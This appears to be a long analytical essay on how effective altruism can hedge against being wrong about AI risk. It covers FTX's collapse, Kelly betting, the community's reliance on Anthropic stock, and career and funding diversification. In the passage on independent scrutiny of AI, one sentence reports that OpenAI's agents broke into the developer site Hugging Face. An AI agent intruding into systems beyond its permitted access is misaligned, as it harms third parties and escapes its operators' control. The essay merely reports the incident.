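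Concentration helped in the ozone case because a small group of chemists kept working on the problem through the years when it looked less serious. When the ozone hole appeared, they already had most of the theory needed to explain it, and governments could act within two years. If the chemists had moved to other problems in 1983, the field would have needed time to regroup.

But the British team that discovered the Antarctic ozone hole was outside that group. It had measured ozone since the 1950s as part of general atmospheric research, long before anyone worried about CFCs. If every atmospheric scientist had worked on the favoured theory, there might have been nobody taking routine measurements in Antarctica. Solving the problem also took only a few hundred specialists and a handful of cooperative manufacturers, so this success is weak evidence for moving thousands of people into one cause.

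### Pandemic preparedness before 2020

Specialists had warned for decades that a severe pandemic would come. In September 2019 an international panel warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill tens of millions of people, and Covid-19 appeared within months.

Years of specialised work helped most clearly with vaccines. Researchers studying the coronavirus that causes MERS, a rarer and deadlier disease, had learned how to hold one of that virus's proteins in the right shape for a vaccine. They applied the method to the new virus almost immediately. The first volunteer received a trial dose about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence. One widely used estimate is that Covid vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

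Much of the other work on pandemic preparedness achieved less. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both then had high death rates from Covid-19. Many plans assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza. Health authorities were also slow to accept that the coronavirus spread through the air. Many experts made the same mistake because they had learned the same rules about how diseases spread. Being right about the size of the danger did not guarantee that the specialists' work would reduce it.

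Doctors and epidemiologists had also survived false alarms. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Several hundred of them developed a rare paralysing condition, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. The field carried on, probably because it had plenty of ordinary diseases to work on between pandemics. Someone who had trained for a swine flu epidemic could still do useful work on measles.

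### Why the cases can't say how likely the AI forecasts are to be wrong

This list isn't a random sample, so four disappointments out of six isn't good evidence of a poor record. Suppose there have been 100 serious warnings of catastrophe and half were right. If one in five of the false warnings becomes famous, but only one in twenty of the true ones, people will remember about ten false warnings and two or three true ones. They would then conclude that 80% of warnings are false, when the real figure is 50%. Prevention adds to the problem because people forget dangers that went away, as many have forgotten the ozone hole.

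Adding more historical cases wouldn't settle whether forecasts of an AI catastrophe are right, because someone would still have to decide which cases resemble AI. The forecasts look almost certainly wrong when compared with religious prophecies, but much more credible when compared with warnings from scientists who had identified a physical mechanism. People usually choose the comparison that matches what they already believe. Direct evidence, such as how fast models are improving and whether safeguards hold, is a better basis for judging the forecasts.

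The cases are more informative about how people fare after a mistake. Those who did best had ordinary work to return to, like the Y2K programmers and the epidemiologists of 1976. ZPG lasted by broadening its aims. The people who suffered most either had given up things they couldn't recover, like the Millerite farmers, or had no say in the forecast, like the men Indian officials forced into sterilisation camps. A software engineer who spends five years on AI safety is in a position much closer to the programmers'. Someone who leaves university for the field, builds no other skills and puts off having children because they expect the world to change by 2033 has taken on some of the farmers' risk.

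How people leave a movement may depend on how exact its forecast was. The Millerites learned in a single day that they were wrong, and thousands had to rebuild their lives at once. Believers in the population forecast could tell themselves for decades that famine was late. Most AI forecasts are probabilities spread over many years, so an error would probably become clear slowly, as it did with population. Other causes would then avoid a sudden influx of people looking for work, but many specialists might stay ten years longer than they should.

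## Shared dependence on one source of money: FTX and AI company shares

Effective altruism lost a major donor in November 2022, when FTX collapsed. A loss like this can happen within a week, whereas a movement can take decades to learn that a forecast was wrong. The community has since found much larger sources of money, most of which depend on the value of AI companies.

### From earning to give to prison

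Bankman-Fried's route to FTX began with the community's career advice. In 2012, when he was a student at MIT who cared about animal welfare, MacAskill suggested he might do more good by earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. He joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary, and 80,000 Hours presented him on its website as an example to follow. In 2017 he founded the trading firm Alameda Research with other members of the community. About half its staff left the next spring, several because they distrusted how he handled money and risk. He started FTX in 2019, and by January 2022 investors valued it at $32 billion.

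The Future Fund opened that February with plans to give at least $100 million in its first year, and said it might give up to $1 billion. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* puts the amount it awarded at about $150–200 million. By estimates from the time, the wealth of the founders of FTX and Alameda made up about 35% of all the money available to the community, and FTX was going to provide between 28% and 40% of the year's longtermist grants.

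On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had issued. Four days later a rival exchange, Binance, said it would sell its holding of the token, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX. FTX couldn't pay them, because Alameda had taken billions of dollars of those deposits. It stopped withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The people running the Future Fund resigned that week. Fortune (2022) reported that they believed the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind it.

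A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy a year later. In March 2024 a judge said he "knew it was wrong" (CNN, 2024), sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he misappropriated billions of dollars from customers and defrauded FTX's investors of more than $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders of more than $1.3 billion.

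Most customers eventually got back the value of their deposits as of November 2022, with interest, though they missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. Part of the money came from FTX's stake in Anthropic, which it had bought for $500 million. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and it would be worth tens of billions today.

### How the damage spread

The Future Fund and Bankman-Fried's other charities had promised money to very different projects. HelixNano, a start-up, was developing a Covid vaccine. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, was investigating how governments prepare for pandemics, and had received only a third of a $5 million grant. Longview, which advises large donors, had been due $15 million. Other grants were for AI safety research and for groups that recruit students into effective altruism. All these projects lost their funding in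 the same week because the money came from one exchange, FTX, even though they didn't rely on the same forecast and a failed vaccine trial would not have affected the newsroom.

Organisations that had already received their grants could lose them too. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate reclaim some payments made before the bankruptcy, including gifts to people who did nothing wrong. For months, grantees didn't know whether they could spend the money. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and several other projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

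The collapse also used up a lot of senior people's time. Effective Ventures commissioned an outside law firm to investigate its links with FTX. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British half of the organisation in January 2023 and finished in late 2024. MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund, stepped back from the board. Nobody seems to have measured how much time all this took, but dealing with lawyers and regulators left managers with less time for their organisations' work, on malaria as well as AI.

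Rethink Priorities surveyed community members after FTX collapsed and found that their satisfaction with the community had dropped by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. About 31% had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures. 47% thought the community had responded well, and 21% disagreed. The damage was real but smaller than the headlines might have suggested. The survey may understate it, because people who had already left in disgust were less likely to answer.

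Most of the public had no opinion of effective altruism to change, since fewer than 3% of adults in a US survey from earlier in 2022 showed that they knew what it was. The damage seems to have been greater among people who deal with the movement professionally. Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says in the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the label "definitely has a lot of baggage", though he still endorses the movement's goal. The harm from this reputational spillover is hard to measure because donors who stay away rarely say so.

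The community had more reason than Sequoia, a venture capital firm that had put about $200 million into FTX, to ask what would happen if FTX failed. The community was relying on FTX for about a third of its money, while a firm like Sequoia spreads its money over many companies and expects some of them to fail. Members often point out that professional investors missed the fraud too, and the community may have had no better chance of detecting a crime. But Time magazine reported in March 2023 that some of the community's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried years earlier from people who had left Alameda.

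People who depend on one donor also have a reason to avoid asking awkward questions. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a contributor who had talked to Bankman-Fried recalls not wanting to insult him even after the crash, in case he became influential again.

The community's other main source of money, the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, also shrank in 2022. In the week before FTX failed, shares in Facebook's parent company were more than 75% below their 2021 peak. Open Philanthropy, which distributed the couple's money, had already cut its planned 2022 giving to GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million. Rising interest rates had hurt both technology shares and cryptocurrency, so having a second large donor helped less than it might have.

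### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried said openly that he was close to risk neutral about money he meant to give away. In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing, under some conditions, such as that the second world really had to be as good as the first.

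Suppose someone repeatedly stakes their whole fortune on a bet that doubles it 51% of the time and otherwise wipes it out. Each bet returns 2% on average, so after ten bets their expected wealth is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, times their original fortune. But they have anything left only if they win all ten, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The average still rises because in that rare case they have 1,024 times their original fortune.

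A gambler who wants their money to last should stake only part of it each time. John L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how large that part should be. Let p be the chance of winning, b the profit on each dollar staked, and f the share of wealth staked in every round. Over many rounds, the logarithm of wealth grows at an average rate of

growth per round = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

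This is highest when

f = p − (1 − p)/b

For the 51% bet, b is 1, so the Kelly rule says to stake 0.51 − 0.49, or 2% of wealth.

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth after ten rounds | Typical (median) wealth | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.22 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Half | 1.10 | 0.24 | 0% |
| 2% (the Kelly rule) | 1.004 | 1.00 | 0% |

The typical wealth of someone who follows the Kelly rule takes about 1,000 rounds to grow by 22%, the gain that the all-in gambler expects after ten. The earlier Tesla and Google example, where an investor's money grew fastest with about 94% in Tesla, is the same calculation with much better odds.

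The Kelly rule is for making money grow, which isn't the same as doing good. A risk-neutral altruist would be right to stake everything every time if twice as much money always did twice as much good, but 1,024 times the community's budget wouldn't do 1,024 times as much good. Karnofsky guesses that ten times the money does about twice the good. If so, doubling a budget raises the good it does by only 23%. One all-in bet at 51% would then reduce the expected good by 37%, and ten in a row by about 99%. Even a risk-neutral altruist should then refuse a single all-in bet unless the chance of winning is above 81%.

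Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly rule and rejected it for himself. In December 2020 he discussed a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under the rule, someone with $100,000 should bet about $10,000. He wrote that he would bet more like $50,000, because the value he placed on money was "closer to linear". This bet is so favorable that staking half his money each time wouldn't have ruined him. His money would still have grown by about 26% a round in the long run, compared with 82% under the rule. The same reasoning becomes dangerous when a bet is only slightly favorable, as in Cowen's game.

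### Risk neutrality and the fraud

None of this excuses what happened at FTX, because the deposits belonged to customers who had never agreed to bet them. Someone can rank their own options by expected good and still refuse to steal, as 80,000 Hours advises. Nearly everyone in the community who endorses risk neutrality does refuse.

Risk neutrality doesn't fully explain the fraud either. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had a sound justification. A cautious person could hold that view too, and many fraudsters have had no philosophy of risk. Risk neutrality may well have made him more willing to gamble once he had customers' deposits, but an honest risk-neutral calculation would also have counted the harm to those customers and to every charity that listed him as a donor. An investor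 who risks only his own stake can lose no more than that stake, but gambling with other people's savings and a movement's reputation can do far more damage.

The collapse of FTX is also no evidence about AI risk, pandemics or bed nets, because it was the failure of a funder, not of a judgement about a cause. Anyone who wants protection from both kinds of failure has to ask what must be true for each project to work and who pays for it.

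### Who pays in 2026

Coefficient Giving is now by far the community's largest funder. Smith reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion this year, and most of the $7 billion it has given so far came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that it directed over $200 million from other donors last year, more than double the previous year's amount. It gave over $1 billion in total last year, so Moskovitz and Tuna still provided roughly four fifths.

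The dependence is heaviest in AI safety. By one rough estimate, philanthropists will give AI safety non-profits $1.6 billion this year, about three quarters of it through Coefficient Giving. Global health relies on the same funder. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, with support from a $1 billion commitment by Coefficient Giving (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

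The new money is at Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three separate pools:

- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it owns.
- About half of the staff take part in a donation programme. They have pledged stock worth about $23 billion at $95 a share, and the company is matching it with about $53 billion more.
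- The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

The first two pools were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. The founders' pledges are additional, but they are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to the company's filing. Each founder holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), so the pledges cover about 1.34 billion shares. Their value has changed a lot in ten months.

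| When (2026) | Price or valuation | Value of the founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| February, private funding round | $380 billion valuation | $38 billion |
| October, latest private price | about $59 a share | $79 billion |
| 18 November, listing price | $83 a share | $112 billion |
| Late November, lowest price | $73.85 a share | $99 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 a share | $143 billion |
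| Early December, close | $119.68 a share | $161 billion |

The February figure comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The October figure matches the "nearly $80 billion" in Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). The latest prices are from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Between the low in late November and early December, the pledges rose in value by $62 billion, about 30 times what Coefficient Giving will give away this year.

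Very little of this wealth is cash yet. In February the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring (ABC News, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). Some of the founders' shares could stay locked up until next November. Nobody knows how much will go to the community's causes. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* says that several of these people have given through GiveWell or pledged a tenth of their income for years, but that it is uncertain whether they will spend the new money the same way. If a tenth of the $156 billion reached those causes, it would be more than twice what Coefficient Giving has ever given away.

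Money from Anthropic shares is safer than FTX's in some ways. Anthropic has a real product and real revenue, and its staff earned their shares legitimately, so a crash wouldn't let creditors take back what charities had already received. The money also comes from thousands of donors who will disagree about what to fund. This protects the community from one person's bad judgement or character, but gives almost no protection against a fall in the share price.

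Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, too. Bass (2026), a hostile critic writing on social media, says that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early last year. Bass also says that this is most of the foundation's portfolio. The growth is plausible, because Anthropic's valuation rose from about $60 billion to over $1 trillion in roughly the same period. The claim about the stock's share of the portfolio is unconfirmed and more doubtful. If it is right, Coefficient Giving's search for new donors will add decision-makers but diversify its funding much less than it seems to, because many of the new donors own the same stock as the old ones.

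### The case for holding AI shares

A donor who cares about AI risk has a good reason to own AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares are worth more just as the danger grows and safety work becomes more urgent. If AI stalls, the shares fall, but there is less to spend the money on. Members of the community call this strategy mission hedging. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran made the general argument in 2017 about foundations that invest in companies whose activities they oppose. For example, a climate charity might do well to own oil shares, since they pay most in the years when oil companies do the most damage.

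The numbers in this example are invented. AI has an even chance of advancing, which raises AI shares by half, or stalling, which lowers them by half, so their average return is zero, the same as cash. A dollar spent on AI safety does 3 units of good if AI advances and 1 if it stalls. A dollar spent on malaria does 2 units either way at today's level of funding. If all of a cause's donors own the shares, its funding rises or falls with them. The good done by one more dollar is inversely proportional to the cause's funding.

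| Cause, and who owns AI shares | Good per dollar if AI advances | Good per dollar if AI stalls | Expected good from $1 in shares | Expected good from $1 in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, this donor only | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| AI safety, all its donors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria, all its donors | 1.33 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |

The first donor to buy AI shares does 25% more good for AI safety than one who keeps cash. This advantage disappears once every donor owns them, because safety groups then have plenty of money when AI advances and very little when it stalls. Christiano described this problem with correlated donors, and it suggests that AI safety already has about as much money in AI shares as it should, or more.

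A community that funds both AI risk work and malaria prevention from AI company shares is investing sensibly for AI risk but poorly for malaria. Children need bed nets just as much in a year when AI companies do poorly, and each remaining dollar would then do three times as much good as in a boom.

The average return matters as well as the match. Many people at Anthropic think the shares are still too cheap, and Transformer reports that buyers were struggling to find staff willing to sell. They may be right, but the Kelly rule suggests that they shouldn't keep all their money in one company. Suppose the share has an even chance each year of doubling or losing 60%. It gains 20% a year on average, but someone with all their money in it would typically lose about 11% a year. Their money would grow fastest with a third of it in the share and the rest in cash. If returns to giving diminish at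 about the logarithmic rate, an altruist should want roughly the same split.

Staff who expect AI to transform the world soon are also the most likely to keep their shares. Their careers, forecasts and donations then all depend on the community's shared assessment of AI. Owning the shares gives them a reason to hope that this assessment is right about how fast AI will advance, and perhaps to play down the danger.

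### When the shares fall and people need to move

Whether the money disappears when the community most needs it depends on how the AI bet fails.

| What happens | Anthropic's shares | Where extra money would do most good |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives soon and Anthropic is among the leaders | Very high | AI safety |
| AGI arrives soon but other companies win | Low | AI safety |
| AI succeeds and ordinary engineering keeps it safe | High | Other causes |
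| Progress stalls | Low | Other causes, and retraining for people who leave AI safety |
| Governments slow AI down to make it safer | Probably low | AI policy and other causes |

In the third row, the community's shared assessment of the risk would be wrong, but it would have a fortune to spend on malaria and animal welfare, which is good news for people who worry about correlated error. The second row is the weak point in mission hedging, because one company's shares are a poor proxy for AI progress in general. Canelakes notes that on 23 November the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares rose by about 6% while Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4%. A donor who wanted their money to track AI progress would own shares in many AI companies, including the ones they trust least.

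In a stall, the community would lose much of its money just when hundreds of people needed to change causes. Supporting 1,000 people for a year while they retrained, at $100,000 each, would cost $100 million. The founders could easily pay for this if they honoured their pledges. Even after a 90% fall from their value at the listing price, the pledges would be worth about $11 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has given away in 15 years. But founders who had just lost 90% of their wealth might revoke their pledges.

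Organisations that expand before the money is secure are in more danger. If a charity grew from 20 staff to 100 on donations of AI shares, and the shares then lost 80% of their value, it would have to cut 80 jobs. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a related point about independent scrutiny of AI. Redwood Research, which OpenAI called in this summer after OpenAI's agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If money for such groups moves with AI valuations, they will have the most when the companies are most powerful, which is useful, but their budgets will also depend on the success of the companies they investigate. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives for that reason. A reviewer with the same policy could still depend on a foundation that owns the shares.

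Coefficient Giving has tried to remove one such conflict. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and from now on it will normally give any shares it gets to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. This is meant to keep the funder's work on AI policy credibly independent, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). As a result, some of the money for nets will depend on how AI companies do. The foundation is better off with the shares, but it would be unwise to count on them when ordering nets, and it has told its donors not to expect cash from the gift for some time.

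A crash would also weaken the usual fallbacks for people who leave AI safety. Technology companies would hire fewer engineers, former staff of AI companies would have smaller savings to live on, and foundations would have less to give for retraining.

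## Ways a community can hedge, and what each costs

The community can most easily prepare for being wrong about AI while AI companies are doing well, because it still has money and its members can find other jobs. Members have suggested several ways to prepare, which guard against different errors.

| Proposal | Error it guards against | Main cost if the shared assessment is right | Who would have to act |
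|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a share for other causes | AI risk is smaller than members think, or AI progress stalls | Less AI safety work | Funders and career advisers |
| Publish conditions for changing course | Members notice a mistake about timing too late | An occasional false alarm | 80,000 Hours, or anyone planning a career |
| Separate AI organisations from general ones | Distrust spreads from AI to other causes | A smaller audience for AI advice, and a second staff to pay | Chief executives and funders |
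| Diversify within AI safety | Members prepare for the wrong date or rely on the wrong method | Less work on the likeliest date and the best method | Research leaders and AI safety funders |
| Widen the AI agenda | Members work on the wrong AI problem | Fewer people in technical safety | Researchers, funders and people who teach introductory courses |
| Keep flexible reserves | Any mistake that people notice in time | Help arrives later | Donors and people with high salaries |

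### Reserving a share for other causes

Money is easier to reserve than people, because a few decision-makers control a large funder's budget. In January 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend about 10% of its available capital for "straightforward charity", which then meant GiveWell's recommendations. It also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year for policy work and another $50 million for scientific research, for about five years. According to Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, causes aimed at the long-term future would probably get at least half of the money.

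Promising a cause a percentage of the budget guards against a wrong view of AI risk, but not against the loss of AI wealth. Suppose a funder with a budget of $1 billion promises 10% to malaria, and a fall in AI shares then cuts the budget to $400 million. Malaria funding drops from $100 million to $40 million. If the funder had instead promised a minimum of $100 million a year, malaria would have kept all of it and AI safety would have lost more.

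How much a community loses by holding people in reserve depends on how quickly returns diminish. In an earlier example, AI safety had ten times the weight of another cause if the shared assessment was right, and no weight if it was wrong. If the assessment is right, holding a reserve does as much damage as losing a certain share of the workforce, and the table shows that share.

| Share of people in the other cause | Cost with logarithmic returns | Cost with linear returns |
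|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 9% |
| 20% | 4% | 18% |
| 30% | 12% | 27% |

With logarithmic returns, the first 10% costs almost nothing, because the best split would put 9% of people in the other cause anyway.

A rule that kept 30% of members outside AI would change nothing today if only a tenth to a fifth of them work on AI, as guessed earlier. The same rule would have more effect on career advice. In 2024, around 12 of the 38 episodes on 80,000 Hours' main podcast feed focused on AI. After narrowing its strategy in 2025, 80,000 Hours tentatively expected about 80% of episodes over the next two years to focus on AI, leaving about 20% for everything else. One listener suggested letting other groups record episodes for the same channel, which 80,000 Hours could reject. That would reserve some of the audience for other causes and take little staff time.

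### Publishing conditions for changing course

80,000 Hours set itself a "reasonably high threshold" for abandoning its focus on AGI, but its 2026 strategy doesn't specify what evidence would meet it. The forum commenter who wanted it to state its conditions suggested that it publicly promise to return to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a certain number of billions of dollars a year, or if models hadn't reached a certain benchmark by 2030, but left both numbers blank.

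AI investment is a useful signal for deciding whether to reverse a bet on AI risk. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill notes that growth in investment is currently making AI progress unusually fast, and that this growth can't continue once AI takes up as much of the economy as it feasibly can. If AI still isn't better than humans by then, the chance that it becomes so in any given year will fall considerably. But investment can also drop because of a financial crisis, or because governments have slowed AI down to make it safer, so a drop shouldn't automatically trigger a reversal.

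Suppose 80,000 Hours is 70% sure of its view of AI timing and promises to change course if AI misses a chosen benchmark. AI has a 10% chance of missing the benchmark if the view is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong, so a miss should lower the organisation's confidence to 23%. The drawback of the promise is a 10% chance of changing course when the view is right. Waiting for a second, independent miss would cut that chance to 1%, but it would also lower the chance of catching a real mistake from 80% to 64% and delay the correction.

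If the community responds gradually, false alarms will do less harm. After one wrong forecast, 80,000 Hours could raise the share of its work on other causes from 20% to 40%, and return to its old focus only after several. The response should also fit the error. If AGI is late, people can move to AI safety work that takes longer to produce results, but if companies no longer need outside specialists, newcomers should choose another cause.

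Someone also has to judge whether AI has met the conditions. An organisation that has spent two years hiring people who care about AI may explain away a failure to meet them, so an outside panel would be more credible. Individuals can make the same kind of plan less formally. MacAskill plans to focus on AI for the next five years and then reassess.

### Separate organisations

Some community members wanted 80,000 Hours to give its AI work a separate name. A staff member replied that the organisation was considering a second website, perhaps called "10,000 Hours", but that she leaned weakly towards changing the existing one. She said that a new organisation would take a lot of work at a time when the change felt urgent, and that a new site would have to build an audience.

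A new site's smaller audience could be a serious drawback if AGI is near. Suppose the site starts with a tenth of the old site's readers and doubles its readership every year. Over its first three years, it would reach less than a quarter as many people as the old site would have. Links from the old site would help, but some forecasters think AGI is less than three years away.

A general name can also bring people to AI. One commenter on the announcement found effective altruism through 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good, and was quite sure he would have skipped a site about AI careers. He said the largest share of his donations last year went to AI. A student organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for career advice, since many of them hadn't chosen a cause.

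These are good reasons to want a general adviser, but it doesn't have to be 80,000 Hours. One commenter said the relevant question was whether another organisation could more easily take over the general advice or the AI advice. In 2025 the general advice was probably easier to replace, because Probably Good already existed and 80,000 Hours had more experienced AI staff. Another commenter thought that if 80,000 Hours clearly changed its name, people would stop assuming it covered global health, which would help organisations like Probably Good.

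A separate name alone does little to prevent reputational spillover. When FTX collapsed, several projects with their own names belonged to one charity, Effective Ventures, and shared its legal troubles. Protecting a project would require a separate board, a separate bank account and, ideally, separate donors. 80,000 Hours' strategy makes its chief executive ultimately responsible for deciding whether to spin out a programme, but somebody else would have to fund it.

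### Diversifying within AI safety

People who are confident that AI is the top problem can still hedge against being wrong about dates and methods. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this matters even more for the community's portfolio than for one person's plans. In an interview that Wiblin summarised in August, Ord put his median date at 2038 but couldn't rule out the next nine months. He wants governments to hedge against an early arrival while building institutions and treaties that may take many years. He also warned that broad uncertainty doesn't entitle people to pick whichever date suits them.

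A community can prepare for several possible AGI dates with the least sacrifice by having people of different ages and experience prepare for different dates. MacAskill assumes the typical member of a university group is 20 years old and about three years away from contributing much to AI safety. A student who joins now would start contributing in late 2029. If AGI arrives in 2028, that student can't help, no matter what they study, so they lose little by preparing for 2040. An experienced engineer could do useful work next month, so they should give more weight to the early dates.

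Diversifying across methods works best when projects don't need the same thing to go right. The three projects in an earlier example all needed AI companies to stay open to outside methods, and they had just over a 50% chance of all failing. Replacing one with an equally promising project that doesn't depend on the companies lowers that chance to 31%. Even if the replacement had a 30% chance of success instead of 40%, the chance of total failure would still fall to 36%, and the expected number of successes would drop only from 1.2 to 1.1.

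### MacAskill's wider agenda

MacAskill's proposal from October 2025 goes beyond what people usually call AI safety. The new causes include:

- preventing a small group from using AI to seize power
- the welfare and legal rights of AI systems
- the character that developers should give AI
- AI that persuades people or damages public debate
- the gradual loss of human influence to AI
- rules for the use of space

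MacAskill suggests that perhaps 15% of people in the community should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, rising to 30% or more over time. He also suggests that about half of the community's online debate should be about preparing for a society with AGI. Such work is more neglected than technical safety, which has many fellowships and, at some companies, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares. He thinks an extra person usually does more good in one of the new areas.

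If MacAskill is right, this hedge brings a net gain. People who think AI takeover is very likely will disagree, and he accepts that they may find his main arguments weak. The new fields also can't absorb many people yet, so he expects most people interested in them to work elsewhere at first and switch when there are more jobs.

The wider agenda is a good hedge against some errors. Work on preventing coups, for example, would still matter if ordinary engineering made AI obedient. MacAskill also expects the new causes to be comparatively more valuable if AGI takes longer.

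A stall is different because most of the new causes depend on AI continuing to advance. Rules for settling space aren't urgent without an explosion of new technology, and a general can't replace an army with AI that isn't capable enough. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a long stall, in which these causes would achieve almost nothing. Then the chance that they all fail is at least 30%, whether the community works on three of them or thirty. Protecting democracy would still be useful, and so would work on persuasion by existing models.

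MacAskill sees a reasonable chance that AI won't be better than humans within ten years, and says the ideal movement is "robust to this scenario". In his plan, that protection comes mainly from keeping global health and farmed animals on the list of causes. He doesn't present the new causes as a hedge against a stall in AI progress.

### Flexible reserves

Johan de Kock, who had spent two years working on AI safety, suggests other ways to diversify in *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*. One is earning to give, since a donor can redirect money as soon as the evidence changes. Another is what he calls a meta career, such as comparing causes, advising donors or building the movement, which can help several causes at once.

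Earning to give and meta work both have drawbacks, as de Kock points out. High earners may lose interest in giving, and someone starting a lucrative career now may have little to donate before AGI arrives. A few meta organisations could steer the whole community in the wrong direction. Movement building is an especially weak hedge if newcomers learn the community's assessment of AI risk. Savings in AI shares are a poor reserve because they would lose value if AI progress stalled.

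Suppose a donation to AI safety now does ten times as much good as one to another cause if the community's shared assessment is right, and no good if it is wrong. A donor could instead hold the money for five years, learn whether the assessment is right, and then give to the better cause. If safety donations become 15% less useful each year, the delayed gift would do 44% as much good for AI safety. Waiting is better than giving to AI safety now only if the donor thinks the assessment has less than about a 15% chance of being right. Holding money in reserve therefore suits donors who seriously doubt the assessment or expect to learn the answer much sooner.

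De Kock's own reason for diversifying is harder to defend. He argues that nobody knows whether reducing extinction risk does more good than harm, partly because a surviving humanity might spread factory farming through space. But this argument is open to the objection described earlier, that people who are clueless about a cause's effects have no reason to support it even in part.

De Kock replied that he did feel clueless about AI safety and now leaned towards acts with shorter chains of effects, such as caring for family or local animals. But he also imagined helping a child who fell off a skateboard and later became a tyrant, and he had no answer if people were clueless about everything. Someone who can't even roughly estimate how likely each cause is to do good can't justify putting 10% of people in AI safety any more than 90%.

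### Who takes the second-best job?

Nobody assigns members of the community to causes, so even if they all agreed that a tenth of them should work outside AI, each could hope that somebody else would do it. 80,000 Hours describes the same problem among donors, who may all wait for someone else to fill a charity's funding gap while its managers waste time raising money.

The easiest people to ask to work on something other than AI are those who already think another cause is better. They give up nothing by their own standards, and there are many of them, since 30% of respondents in the 2024 EA Survey rated global health a top priority. De Kock counts specialising in a single cause as a way to diversify, because the community still covers many causes. But if most specialists choose AI, another AI specialist doesn't add to that diversity.

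If too few people prefer other causes, the people who move should be those who would give up the least good by leaving AI. Suppose 1,000 people have to fill 100 jobs in another cause. Of those people, 850 would each do 10 units of good in AI or 4 in the other cause. The remaining 150 are doctors and others with useful training, who would each do 7 in AI or 6 in the other cause. If the assessment of AI risk is right, choosing 100 people by lottery loses 525 units of good on average, while choosing 100 from that group of 150 loses 100.

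The person who would do a job best is sometimes more useful in a different one, as the earlier example of Nora, the young doctor, and Tom, the programmer, showed. A doctor who would be excellent at AI policy might still be the right person to work on malaria.

Taking turns in other causes wastes more training than having a few people give up AI work for good, though it sounds fairer. If 1,000 people each spent four years of a forty-year career in another cause, and needed three of those years to learn the job, they would do 1,000 useful years of work in total. A hundred people who spent their whole careers in that cause would do 3,700, after the same three years of training each.

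Close decisions are a good place to compromise. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who values one option at 10 units and another at 11, while other members value them at 30 and 10. It recommends the first option, because the person gives up 1 unit by their own estimate and the others gain 20 by theirs. The disagreement is also some evidence that the person has misjudged the options, and the goodwill may bring favours later. This reasoning wouldn't, and shouldn't, persuade someone who thinks AI work is ten times as good as the alternative.

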